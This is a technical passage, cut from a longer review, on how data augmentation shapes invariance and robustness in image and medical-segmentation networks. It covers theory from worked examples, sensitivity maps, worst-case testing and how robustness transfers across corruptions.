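3. If f has the lowest possible loss and no other predictor equals it, the second predictor must be f itself. So f(h(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every h in the group.

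If several linear predictors tie for the lowest loss, some of them may not be invariant, but at least one is if the loss is convex, as squared loss is. Averaging the outputs of any of the tied predictors over all the group's transformations of the input gives an invariant linear predictor, and its loss is no higher because the loss function is convex.

The smallest example is an image of two pixels, (a, b), with a group of two transformations, doing nothing and swapping the pixels. The model returns w₁a + w₂b. The two training images are (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 0.6. Without augmentation, the best weights are 1 and 0.6, and swapping the pixels of either image changes the output by 0.4. With augmentation, training swaps the pixels half of the time, so each image appears equally often with the labels 1 and 0.6. The best output for both images is then 0.8, so both weights are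 0.8. Swapping the pixels no longer changes the output, but the model still responds to the total brightness, a + b. Augmenting with noise would have shrunk both weights, whereas augmenting with swaps removes only the difference between them.

Augmentation removes the model's sensitivity to a swap completely only if the draw is uniform. If training swaps the pixels only 10% of the time, the best weights are 0.96 and 0.64, and a swap still changes the output by 0.32.

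Augmenting over only part of the range of rotations can leave a model sensitive to rotations outside that part. For example, suppose the images are rings of four pixels, and every training image has the top pixel lit and the label 1. Rotation moves the light around the ring. If the augmentation range is a quarter turn in either direction, the light reaches the top, left and right pixels, and training brings their weights to 1. The bottom pixel is dark in every augmented image, so its weight does not affect the loss and keeps its starting value. If that value was zero, the model returns 0 after a half turn. In a real network, positions share weights, so some tolerance may extend beyond the augmentation range, but the training objective does not require it.

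For segmentation, the same argument leads to equivariance. The second predictor then has to apply h to the image, run f, and undo h on the resulting mask.

### What averaging does to the loss

Augmentation can also help a model learn from few examples. Chen, Dobriban and Lee begin with data whose distribution really is invariant: an image and its transformed version are equally likely, and their labels are distributed in the same way. Let q be any quantity computed from an example X, and let q̄ be the average of q over all the transformed versions gX, where g is a random member of the group. The two have the same mean, and their variances satisfy

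Var[q(X)] = Var[q̄(X)] + E[Var_g(q(gX))]

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging never increases the variance. If q is the loss, the averaged loss on a small training set is a less noisy estimate of the loss over all possible patients, and the model is less likely to fit chance patterns in that set.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the correct value for both images is 0.8 and annotators make independent errors with a variance of 0.04. Without augmentation, each weight depends on one annotation, so its variance is also 0.04. With augmentation, both weights equal the mean of the two annotations, which has a variance of 0.02. Chen, Dobriban and Lee also ran a small image-classification experiment in which random mirroring and cropping raised test accuracy, especially when they trained on half of the data. One would expect this result if augmentation reduces variance.

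When the data are only approximately invariant, averaging introduces a bias. Suppose the correct values for the two images are 0.9 and 0.7. The augmented model predicts 0.8 on average for both, and this bias of 0.1 raises its expected squared error from 0.02 to 0.03, still below the 0.04 of the model without augmentation. If the correct values are 1.0 and 0.6, the bias adds 0.04 instead, and the total of 0.06 is higher than the error without augmentation. Chen, Dobriban and Lee derive a general trade-off of this kind, which depends partly on the distance between the distributions of the original and transformed data. Most heart scans are close to a standard orientation, so large rotations change their distribution substantially.

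A model can have an invariant loss without being invariant itself. The averaged loss is the same for an image and its transformed version, whatever the model's weights. With weights of 1 and 0.6, for example, the averaged loss is invariant, but the model's output still changes by 0.4 after a swap. Averaging a trained model's outputs over the whole group of transformations makes them invariant, but it requires running the model several times for each scan.

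Dao and colleagues describe more directly what augmentation does to a model. They study classifiers that turn an input into a list of features φ(x) by a fixed rule and then apply a linear model, w·φ(x). Kernel methods, a family of techniques that compare inputs through such features, work this way. Let ψ(x) be the average of the features over all transformed versions of x. If the transformations change the features only slightly, the augmented loss for one image is approximately

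ℓ(w·ψ(x), y) + ½ ℓ″ · Var_θ[w·φ(T(x, θ))]

where ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss, its second derivative with respect to the output. The model in effect learns from averaged features, which vary less under transformation than the original ones, and pays a penalty for any variance that remains in its output. For squared loss, ℓ″ is 2 and the formula is exact. With raw pixel values as features and noise as the transformation, the averaged features are the original pixels and the variance is s²‖w‖², the penalty derived above.

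The penalty is strong where the curvature of the loss, ℓ″, is large. For the logistic loss, common in classification, ℓ″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty on changes in the raw scores (logits) is about 25 times weaker at 0.99 than at 0.5. This may be one reason why the augmented digit classifier of Moskalev and colleagues had steady accuracy but unsteady logits.

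Dao and colleagues tested the approximation on handwritten digits and small photographs, augmented by rotation, cropping or blur. It was closer to the true augmented loss when it included the variance penalty than when it used averaged features alone. In a small convolutional network, averaging the features made little difference compared with training without augmentation. They suggest that the variance penalty may dominate in networks that learn their own features, but acknowledge that the theory does not hold exactly for deep networks.

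Another experiment used kernel classifiers with features averaged over rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction, and tested them on randomly rotated images.

| Training | Digits | Photographs | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.1% | 39.4% | 57.3% |
| Augmentation | 97.6% | 45.3% | 59.4% |
| Averaged features | 97.6% | 45.2% | 58.8% |

Feature averaging reproduced nearly all the gain on digits and photographs. The mammogram results provide little evidence because accuracy varied by several percentage points between repeated runs.

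### Built-in invariance, augmentation and penalties

A developer who wants an invariant model can also build the invariance into the network or add a term to the loss that penalizes sensitivity. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares these two methods with augmentation.

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinear steps between them. The layers multiply into a single matrix W, so the network can compute only linear functions. If a middle layer is narrow, W has limited rank, meaning that its outputs all depend on a few combinations of the inputs. The average of two matrices within this rank limit may exceed it, so these matrices do not form a convex set, and the averaging argument for linear predictors no longer applies directly.

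Duan and Montúfar analyse squared loss and finite groups in which repeating one basic transformation, such as a quarter turn, produces all the others. Let X hold the n training inputs and Y their labels. The penalty method minimises

(1/n)‖WX − Y‖² + λ‖WG‖²

where G is the identity matrix minus the matrix of the basic transformation. WG captures how the outputs change under that transformation and is zero exactly when the network is invariant. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

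Their main theorem covers transformations that preserve the length of the input vector, as any rearrangement of pixels does. If augmentation applies every transformation in the group to every training image, the best network trained this way is the same as the best network with built-in invariance. This holds even with the narrow layer. Under full augmentation, the best matrix without a rank limit is already invariant. Imposing the limit amounts to splitting a closely related matrix into simple components and keeping the strongest, and all of these components are invariant too.

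The two methods also share their critical points, the matrices at which the loss is flat in every permitted direction. One of these is the global optimum. The others are saddles, where the loss still falls in some directions, so training can slow down near them but can't get stuck in a worse minimum. The penalty can add more saddles. One example is a network with four inputs, four outputs and a middle layer of one unit, with a transformation that swaps the pixels within each of two pairs. For typical data, Duan and Montúfar's formulas give two critical points each for augmentation and built-in invariance, and four for the penalty.

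The penalty also leaves some sensitivity at any finite strength. In the two-pixel example, the best weights differ by 0.4 / (1 + 8λ). This difference falls from 0.4 without a penalty to about 0.04 at λ = 1, and approaches zero only as λ goes to infinity.

This is a reason for developers to use augmentation where an invariant architecture is hard to design. Full augmentation with quarter turns takes more computation because it quadruples the number of training images. Duan and Montúfar caution that the three methods generally have different optima when the loss is not squared or the model is more complicated. Chen, Dobriban and Lee find that augmentation sometimes uses data less efficiently than a method that permits only invariant solutions.

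### Bounds from information theory

The most recent analysis does not require the data to be invariant. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, study the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's expected error on the original data distribution and its error on the augmented training set. With m training examples and n random transformations of each, they prove that the average gap is at most

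R · (√(2K) + √(2I/m) + √(2J/n))

Here the last term is simplified, since the theorem averages it over the training examples. R reflects how widely the loss can vary and is ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. The other letters stand for different ways in which training can mislead:

- K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and augmented distributions. It is zero if the transformations leave the distribution unchanged.
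- I is the mutual information between the training examples and the learned weights, or how much the weights reveal about the particular examples. A high value suggests memorisation.
- J is the mutual information between the transformations drawn for an example and the learned weights. It is zero if training uses the whole group.

Stronger augmentation tends to increase K and reduce I. Bouyahia and colleagues measure augmentation strength by the "group diameter". For each input, they take the average distance that a random transformation moves it, and the group diameter is the largest of these averages. They conclude that moderate augmentation gives the best balance.

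The worked example supports only part of that conclusion. It estimates the mean of normally distributed data with added normal noise. For one-dimensional data with a variance of 1, the formula gives a K term of 0.15R when the noise has a variance of 0.25, and 0.44R when it has a variance of 1. As the noise gets stronger, the I term falls as expected, but the overall bound rises. The example therefore shows the opposing effects but no benefit from moderate augmentation. However, the true gap can fall even when its upper bound rises.

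J describes how the weights depend on the transformations drawn in training, whereas a sensitivity curve describes how the output changes when the input is transformed. So a small J does not show that the model has become invariant, although Bouyahia and colleagues read it as a sign that it has. If training uses the whole group, J is zero whether or not the model is invariant. The bound also concerns new data from the original source, so a hospital with a different scanner cannot rely on it directly.

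### What real networks lack

Practical augmentation rarely covers a whole group. For example, the better heart network in the study by Chen, Bai and colleagues used limited ranges of rotation and scale, which are not groups. Strong brightening cannot be undone, because it turns different light grey pixels white and later darkening cannot recover their differences. Even when the transformations do form a group, training uses only a limited number of random draws from it.

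The proofs also describe the exact optimum, but training a real network stops short of it, and there may be many equally good optima. Suppose the two-pixel model may use only one of its pixels. With full augmentation, the best weights are either (0.8, 0) or (0, 0.8). These solutions are swapped versions of each other and have the same loss, but neither is invariant. Their average is invariant, but it uses both pixels, which the restriction forbids. A large network is far less restricted and can usually represent an invariant solution, but training may still arrive at a different one.

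Finally, the objective contains only transformed versions of the training images. This is harmless for a linear model, because equal weights make it invariant for every possible image. A nonlinear network can be invariant on the training data and sensitive elsewhere. Take the two-pixel function

f(a, b) = a + b + c · max(0, a − b − 1)

and suppose that the two pixels never differ by more than 1 in the training images. The last part is then zero for every training image and its swapped copy, so training cannot influence c. If c happens to be 1, the image (3, 0) gives 5 and its swapped version gives 3.

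Hounie and colleagues define approximate invariance by taking the largest change in loss that any of the transformations can cause for each image and averaging it over the data distribution, so images that never occur in that distribution do not count. Scans from a new hospital may well be such images, and only tests on unfamiliar data can show whether the learned tolerance extends to them.

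## How the kind and range of augmentation shape sensitivity

How far augmentation lowers a real network's sensitivity depends on the kind and strength of the transformations used in training. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, ran a small comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained networks on the original digits and on digits altered by rotation, shifting, shearing or zooming, then tested them on both original and altered digits. The network trained on originals recognised 99.3% of the original digits. The table lists some of the other accuracies.

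| Alteration | Setting | Trained on originals, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered | Trained on altered, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 30 | 96.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Rotation | 60 | 75.0% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Rotation | 90 | 57.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Shift | 0.5 | 17.0% | 86.8% | 98.1% |
| Zoom | 0.5 to 1.5 | 90.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Zoom | 2.5 to 3.5 | 23.6% | 97.2% | 17.2% |

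Training on rotated digits almost eliminated the drop in scores caused by rotation, and it lowered scores on upright digits by less than one percentage point. Ahuja and colleagues do not specify whether a setting of 90 means a fixed 90-degree turn or any turn up to 90 degrees. The high scores on upright digits suggest a range that includes zero, since a network trained only on digits turned on their side would probably do poorly on upright ones.

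Training on the second zoom range, 2.5 to 3.5, moved the range of zooms the network tolerated instead of widening it. This range excludes the neutral value of 1, which leaves the image unchanged. The network recognised 97.2% of the zoomed digits but only 17.2% of the originals, where guessing would give about 10%. A developer can avoid this by including the neutral value in the augmentation range or by mixing unaltered images into the training data.

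Augmentation also failed to repair all the damage from the largest shift, probably because moving a digit by half the width of the image pushes much of it out of the frame, and training cannot recover the lost information.

### Sensitivity maps of the cerebellum

Testing a few settings cannot show the shape of the range a network tolerates. In *Investigation of biases in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (2022), Daniel Güllmar and colleagues drew complete sensitivity maps for networks that differed only in their augmentation. The heart studies by Ankenbrand and colleagues lacked this comparison. Güllmar's networks outlined the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, in three-dimensional MR scans.

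The training data came from one hospital in Essen, Germany. Güllmar and colleagues report 150 scans in the text, of 130 healthy people and 20 patients with a shrunken cerebellum, but their table of scan orientations adds up to 188. They tested the network on 30 more scans from Essen and on two outside collections. One had 20 scans of adolescents, some with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, from a public segmentation challenge, and the other had 18 scans from the Internet Brain Segmentation Repository. Both outside collections stored the image axes differently from the Essen scans, so the heads appeared turned in the network's input.

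They trained five versions of the network:

- **No augmentation.**
- **Mirroring.** The training program flipped each scan along each of the three axes with a probability of 50%.
- **Mirroring and rotation.** It also turned scans by 0, 30 or 50 degrees about the horizontal axis on which a head nods.
- **Intensity changes.** It altered the brightness values by a random quadratic formula. To keep the changes realistic, Güllmar and colleagues first worked out which formulas would turn the brightness distribution of one real scan into that of another, for every pair of scans.
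- **Mirroring and intensity changes.**

On unaltered test scans, augmentation did not improve results for the Essen sample, and the version with added rotations did significantly worse, possibly because it had learned to handle orientations that never occur in its home hospital's scans. Augmentation significantly improved results for both outside samples, mainly through mirroring and rotation. Intensity changes alone helped only a little, but combining them with mirroring gave the best results. The experiment did not test whether combining rotations with intensity changes would work even better.

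For the rotation maps, Güllmar and colleagues turned each scan about two axes, from −180 to +180 degrees in steps of 20, which gave 19 × 19 = 361 orientations per scan. They averaged the Dice scores over 11 scans from each sample. Without augmentation, the maps were dark except for a few bright spots. The network produced meaningful outlines only when a scan had the same orientation as the training data, whether the scan came from Essen or elsewhere.

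Mirroring made the maps symmetric, as expected, because flipping an image along one axis and then the other is the same as turning it by 180 degrees. A network that handles flipped scans should therefore handle half turns as well. However, no combination of flips produces a quarter turn. On one of the adolescents' scans, turning the image by about 90 degrees raised the score of the network trained with mirroring from 0.74, for the scan as stored, to 0.94. At a worse angle, the network scored 0.42.

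Adding rotations flattened the maps and raised the average score. The spacing of the training angles helps explain why. Combined with the flips, rotations of 30 and 50 degrees also produce rotations of −30, −50, ±130 and ±150 degrees about the same axis. No angle is then more than 40 degrees from a training angle, compared with 90 degrees with flips alone. Even a coarse set of rotations can therefore cover much of the range if the network tolerates moderate departures from the training angles.

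The intensity maps covered 17 scale factors, from one fifth to five, and 17 offsets, or 289 settings for each of 14 scans per sample. The network trained without augmentation had the lowest average scores, and its scores fell most steeply as intensity changed. For the outside samples, combining mirroring with intensity changes gave the highest averages and the least variation across settings. For the Essen scans, intensity changes alone gave the highest average. Orientation may affect scores even on a brightness map, because a network that cannot recognise a turned head will score badly at every brightness.

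These intensity maps are harder to apply to a new scanner than the rotation maps. Preprocessing rescaled each scan to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which cancels any positive scale factor and any offset. The tested changes must therefore have been applied after that step, and a new scanner that differed only in scale and offset would not affect the network. Real scanners also change the contrast between tissues in more complicated ways, and Güllmar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear change cannot reproduce these.

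### Off-centre peaks

A sensitivity map also contains information about the test scan, because a difference in position from the training data shifts the whole pattern, as may have happened with the lopsided range in the first heart study. If φ₀ is the usual angle of the head in the training data and φ is its angle in the scan, the score is highest at a rotation of

θ* = φ₀ − φ

A peak at zero means that the scan already matches the training data, and a peak at −90 degrees means that it is a quarter turn away. In the network trained without augmentation, the scans from the repository gave a peak at about 0 degrees on one axis and −90 degrees on the other. Rotating the scans by these angles puts them in the most common orientation in the training data, except for a left-right flip.

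Comparing the peaks of several scans shows what kind of mismatch is present. When the peaks of all scans from a new source lie at the same off-centre position, the source differs systematically from the training data, and rotating every scan by the same angle before use can nearly eliminate the problem. Scattered peaks suggest that individual scans are badly aligned, so each would need its own correction. The same reasoning applies to brightness or any other parameter an analyst can vary.

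The method works best with a network that has had little augmentation. A flat map has no clear peak. A map that mirroring has made symmetric may have several equally high peaks, and the analyst cannot tell which corresponds to the training orientation. Augmentation that makes a network easier to reuse can therefore hide how a new source differs from the old one. The step size also limits precision, since a peak on a 20-degree grid may be up to 10 degrees from the true optimum.

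### Nerve tracts and a wide augmentation range

The second case in the same study tested whether augmentation over a wide, continuous range makes a model perform equally well throughout that range. It used TractSeg, a published network that outlines 72 bundles of nerve fibres in diffusion MR scans, which record the directions in which water moves through the brain. Its developers trained it on 105 subjects from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. They released two sets of weights, and for the later set they also randomly rotated the training data by up to 45 degrees in either direction about all three axes.

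Güllmar and colleagues tested both sets on seven healthy volunteers. They first aligned each brain to a standard template and then rotated it about two axes, from −16 to +16 degrees in steps of 2, again giving 289 settings. They chose this narrow range because the score of the older weights fell rapidly beyond 20 degrees.

With the older weights, the scores declined in every direction from a peak, and for several volunteers the peak lay away from zero on the nodding axis. Small differences in anatomy or imperfect alignment to the template could explain this offset. Güllmar and colleagues describe the maps for the newer weights but don't show them. They report that the high-scoring areas became broader, but that the scores still declined around the peak in a similar way and the peaks stayed in roughly the same places. So training on rotations of up to 45 degrees did not produce uniform performance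 even within 16 degrees. The augmented loss rewards good average performance and doesn't require every angle to score equally well.

For eight selected pairs of tracts, the newer weights scored higher than the older ones on brains in the standard position, and turning each brain to its best angle raised the scores further. For some tracts, the older weights at the best angle scored higher than the newer weights in the standard position. Better alignment could therefore improve scores as much as rotational augmentation does. However, the comparison favors alignment because the best angle was chosen from 289 settings that include the standard position, so its score can't be lower than the standard position's.

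The reference masks are a larger weakness. No expert had outlined the tracts, so Güllmar and colleagues combined each volunteer's 289 predicted masks into a consensus with STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates a probable true mask from several imperfect ones. If the network misses the same part of a tract at every angle, the consensus misses it too and the score does not drop. They also calculated a separate consensus for each map, so they regard the maps as qualitative. The newer weights may score higher partly because their predictions agree more with one another, and the study cannot separate this from greater accuracy. The cerebellum results are stronger evidence because the masks used there were prepared independently.

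### Average and worst-case tolerance

Because averages can hide rare failures, average-case and worst-case tolerance need separate measures. Let a(θ) be a model's accuracy on a test set after transformation with parameter θ. Average-case tolerance is the mean of a(θ) over the settings expected in use, and worst-case tolerance is its minimum:

A = E_θ[a(θ)]  and  W = min_θ a(θ)

In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) searched for the combinations of image changes that most reduced the accuracy of small digit classifiers. They used ten kinds of change to colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness, with 211 choices of type and strength in total. Applying three in succession gives 211³, or about 9.4 million, combinations.

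A random search drew 10,000 combinations and kept the worst. An evolutionary search started with ten random combinations, then in each round favoured the most damaging ones, exchanged parts between them and made random changes. After 99 rounds, it had tried only 1,000 combinations.

The networks scored 99.3% on the original digits and handled a substantial share of the random combinations. The worst combination from the random search reduced accuracy to 16.0%, averaged over six training runs, and the worst from the evolutionary search reduced it to 12.2%. The most damaging combinations are rare, so they barely lower average accuracy across combinations.

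Networks trained on random combinations from the same set scored 94.1% and 92.7% under the worst combinations from the two searches. Volpi and Murino then searched for a network's weaknesses during training and added the combinations they found to the augmentation. This raised the worst-case scores to about 98%, with a loss of at most 0.1 points on the original digits. Random augmentation therefore achieved most of the improvement, and targeted augmentation removed well over half of the remaining errors. *From Snow to Rain*, by Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, also studies training that combines random coverage with an adversarial search, on images of traffic signs in snow and rain.

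The first premise of the argument for reuse requires acceptable performance throughout a stated range, so a good average does not establish it. The right worst case depends on how the new source differs. Volpi and Murino apply the same combination to every image, which resembles a new scanner that alters all its scans alike. Tilt varies from patient to patient, so an analyst would search for the worst angle separately for each scan. Suppose a model fails on one patient only at +20 degrees and on another only at −20 degrees. Separate searches would find both failures, but testing both patients at the same angle would find at most one.

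Neither search proves that a model is safe, because each may miss the worst combination. Volpi and Murino also did not formally check that a digit remained legible after three changes. They relied on mild types of change and short combinations. In medicine, an analyst would have to confirm that an expert could still read the image at the worst setting, since failure on an unreadable image provides little information about the model.

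### Choosing augmentation from measured sensitivity

Güllmar and colleagues suggest using sensitivity maps to select augmentation, because drawing one takes much less computation than training a network for every candidate range. Shen, Li and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training*, had already built sensitivity analysis into the training of models for autonomous driving. Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation*, made the analysis fast enough to repeat while a segmentation network trains. They report that their analysis runs about 10 times faster than earlier sensitivity analysis and needs about 200 times less storage.

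An earlier version of the work, Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, explains the procedure:

1. Train the network on unaltered images for a warm-up period.
2. Take 24 basic transformations. Twelve make one colour component lighter or darker, ten shear, shift or rotate the image in either direction, and the last two add blur and noise.
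3. For each transformation, measure how the network's accuracy falls as the strength α rises from 0 to 1, and choose five strengths from the resulting curve.
4. Continue training on images altered by one randomly chosen transformation at a time, at one of its five strengths, with some images left unaltered.
5. Repeat the measurement at four equal intervals during training, because the network's weaknesses change as it learns.

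The choice of strengths in step 3 depends on two quantities. The accuracy A(α) is the mean intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap of two masks by their combined area and averages the result over the classes. The distance K(α) measures how far the altered images have moved from the originals, according to the features that a fixed, pretrained network extracts from them. Zheng and colleagues combine the two in a curve that rises from 0 to 2:

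g(α) = [A(0) − A(α)] / [A(0) − A(1)] − K(α) / K(1) + 2α

The first term is the share of the total accuracy loss reached by strength α, and the second is the share of the total change in the images. The third term keeps the chosen strengths spread over the range. The five strengths are those at which g reaches 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Suppose that at α = 0.2 the images have undergone 20% of their total change. If 20% of the total accuracy loss has also occurred, g is 0.4 and the first strength is 0.2. If 50% of the loss has already occurred, g is 0.7, so the first strength must be lower. The method thus places more training strengths where accuracy falls quickly.

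In one published comparison, the strengths for lightening the green component were about 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.62 and 1. The strengths for darkening the whole image were almost evenly spaced, at 0.20, 0.40, 0.59, 0.80 and 1.

Measuring the whole curve would be slow, so the program begins with a straight line from 0 to 2 and reads off provisional strengths. It then tests the network at the strength with the greatest uncertainty, redraws the curve through the new point and repeats until the uncertainty is small. This works only if g rises steadily with the strength, which Zheng and colleagues say is approximately true. They separate left and right rotations for the same reason.

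During training, each of the 24 transformations and the unaltered image has a 1/25 chance of being used. Within a transformation, the probability of choosing a strength is proportional to the square of the network's accuracy at that strength. With accuracies of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the mildest strength would have a probability of 38% and the most severe 3%. The formula favours easy images, which is the intent described in the accompanying text. However, the caption of the overview figure in the same preprint describes the opposite weighting, in which the network trains more on the strengths it handles worst. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code to see which weighting it uses.

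The preprint compares guided augmentation with the best training recipe that a standard segmentation toolkit provides for each of seven datasets. The scores are mean IoU in per cent, on unaltered test images and on images with ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Dataset | Unaltered, standard | Unaltered, guided | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse (abdominal CT) | 65.1 | 70.4 | 31.0 | 37.1 |
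| Cityscapes (streets) | 69.9 | 71.8 | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| A2I2Haze (ground robot) | 71.1 | 70.5 | 37.6 | 39.9 |
| Potsdam (aerial) | 66.7 | 67.0 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| LoveDA (aerial) | 46.6 | 46.5 | 21.3 | 21.5 |
| ADE20K (everyday scenes) | 33.7 | 33.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| VOC2012 (everyday scenes) | 30.7 | 30.2 | 12.9 | 12.1 |

The medical dataset gained the most. Several differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs. Even the improved scores on corrupted images are still far below the scores on unaltered images.

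These gains combine the effect of the transformations with the effect of choosing their strengths by sensitivity. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues trained a Cityscapes network on the same transformations without the sensitivity analysis. It scored 69.7 on unaltered images, against 71.8 with the analysis. The analysis helped most on the training transformations, whose effects it had measured, raising the score from 52.9 to 58.4. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, it raised the score from 31.4 to 32.6. On real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the network without the analysis did slightly better, at 27.1 against 26.3. (The column headings for these weather results appear to be swapped, since a class's IoU cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the network finds.)

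The kind of transformation mattered more than the choice of strengths. On unaltered street scenes, the network scored 42.4 when trained with colour changes, blur and noise but no geometric transformations, and 70.2 when trained with geometric transformations alone. Zheng and colleagues also claim that their full method doubles the score of a baseline without augmentation, from 35.7 to 71.8. But that baseline scored higher on altered images (44.5) than on unaltered ones, which suggests a problem with the baseline, so the comparison with the standard recipe is more informative.

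Sensitivity analysis is only one guide for adaptive augmentation. In *ADA*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2025) aim to prepare medical segmentation models for unseen sources when all the training data come from one source. After experiments on seven datasets, they conclude that adaptive augmentation is more likely to cover the diversity of unseen sources.

### More data in place of augmentation

Large vision models learn from far more images than the networks above, and a varied collection may already contain the tilts, lighting conditions and camera faults that augmentation imitates. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be why their method helped least on the everyday scenes of ADE20K and VOC2012, which they describe as typically larger and more diverse. But the datasets also differ in subject and number of classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. A cleaner test would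 train the same network on growing portions of one dataset, with and without augmentation. Chen, Dobriban and Lee did this with two sizes in a small image-classification experiment, and augmentation helped more when they used only half of the data.

Architecture may reduce the benefit too. On Cityscapes, guided augmentation improved on the standard recipe by 2.0 points with PSPNet, a convolutional network, but by only 0.03 points with SegFormer, a newer transformer-based model. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to SegFormer's greater built-in robustness. Neither is a large general-purpose vision model, so both results are weak evidence about such models. Mielcarz and colleagues found that artefacts in brain scans shifted the internal representations of five pretrained medical networks, so pretraining does not guarantee invariance.

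The two-pixel model from the theory shows why the answer depends on what augmentation is for. With correct values of 0.9 and 0.7 and one annotation per image, augmentation lowered the expected squared error despite its bias. With k annotations per image, the error is 0.04/k without augmentation and 0.01 + 0.02/k with it. The two errors are therefore equal with two annotations, and with four the error is higher with augmentation (0.015) than without it (0.010). In this example, more data from the original source can replace augmentation if the goal is accuracy on that source.

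Additional data reduce sensitivity only if they contain the variation in question. The model without augmentation learns weights of 0.9 and 0.7 however many annotations it receives, and swapping the pixels still changes its output by 0.2. Similarly, thousands more brain scans from Essen in the usual orientation would have taught the cerebellum network little about scans that another hospital stores rotated by 90 degrees.

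## Whether learned robustness carries over to other changes and other data

Training a network on rotated heart scans makes it more tolerant of rotation in scans from the same source. But a hospital's new scanner may produce images with noise or blur that the developer never used in training, and those images show different patients. The network's robustness may therefore need to carry over to both other transformations and other datasets. Researchers largely agree that training on one transformation gives limited help with another, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether invariance learned on one dataset holds on another.

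### From one transformation to another

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on one type of distortion and tested them on others. The training slightly improved performance on another distortion in a few cases, but in others the network did worse than one trained on ordinary colour images. The clearest failure was between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look rather similar to a person, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

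In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each with a single type of image transformation. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which they had not used in training. Networks trained with geometric transformations, such as sideways shifts, did much better than one trained on clean images, but training with colour changes brought no benefit.

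Shifts help because the training program overlaid several transformed copies of the same image, as well as applying transformations one after another. For example, if a row of six pixels has brightness 0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 0, averaging it with copies shifted one and two pixels to the right gives 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0. A camera that moved steadily sideways during the exposure would record much the same row. The network was therefore trained on something very close to motion blur, although motion blur was not among the training transformations.

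To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a classifier trained with standard augmentation only and recorded the activations h(x) of its last hidden layer. They described each transformation t by the average change it causes in those activations:

F(t) = E_x[h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

MSD = min_{a ∈ A} ‖F(a) − E_c[F(c)]‖

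Here A is a sample of 100,000 transformations drawn from the scheme, and E_c averages over random instances of the corruption. The MSD depends only on the training transformation closest to that average. For example, suppose F has two coordinates and the corruption lies at (4, 0). A broad scheme with transformations at (3, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 6) has an MSD of 1. A narrow scheme with every transformation at (2, 0) has an MSD of 2. Comparing the schemes' averages would reverse the order, because the broad scheme's average is about 5.1 from the corruption and the narrow scheme's is 2.

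To justify using the minimum, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. A network evidently needs only occasional examples of a corruption, or of something like it, to learn to handle it.

For the main experiment, they formed every possible subset of nine basic transformations, five geometric and four of colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained networks with these schemes and measured their error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if sorting the schemes by distance also sorts them by error. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for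 motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The weak correlation for brightness limits the measure's use in hospitals, where scanners often differ in brightness.

An augmentation scheme's resemblance to a specific corruption does seem to affect how well a network handles that corruption. Adding sideways shifts greatly reduced a scheme's distance to motion blur but had little effect on its distance to impulse noise, which looks quite different. Adding solarisation, which inverts the bright parts of an image, did the reverse. The networks' errors followed the same pattern. The number of transformations alone would not easily explain this, though schemes with more transformations tend to come closer to every corruption and may also make a network more robust in general.

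### Losses on dissimilar corruptions

If much of augmentation's success on ImageNet-C comes from augmentations resembling the test corruptions, the leading methods should do worse on different corruptions. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a network trained with standard augmentation would make about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at other methods' results. The table lists error rates on ImageNet. The last column shows the share of each method's improvement over standard augmentation that remained on the new set.

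| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

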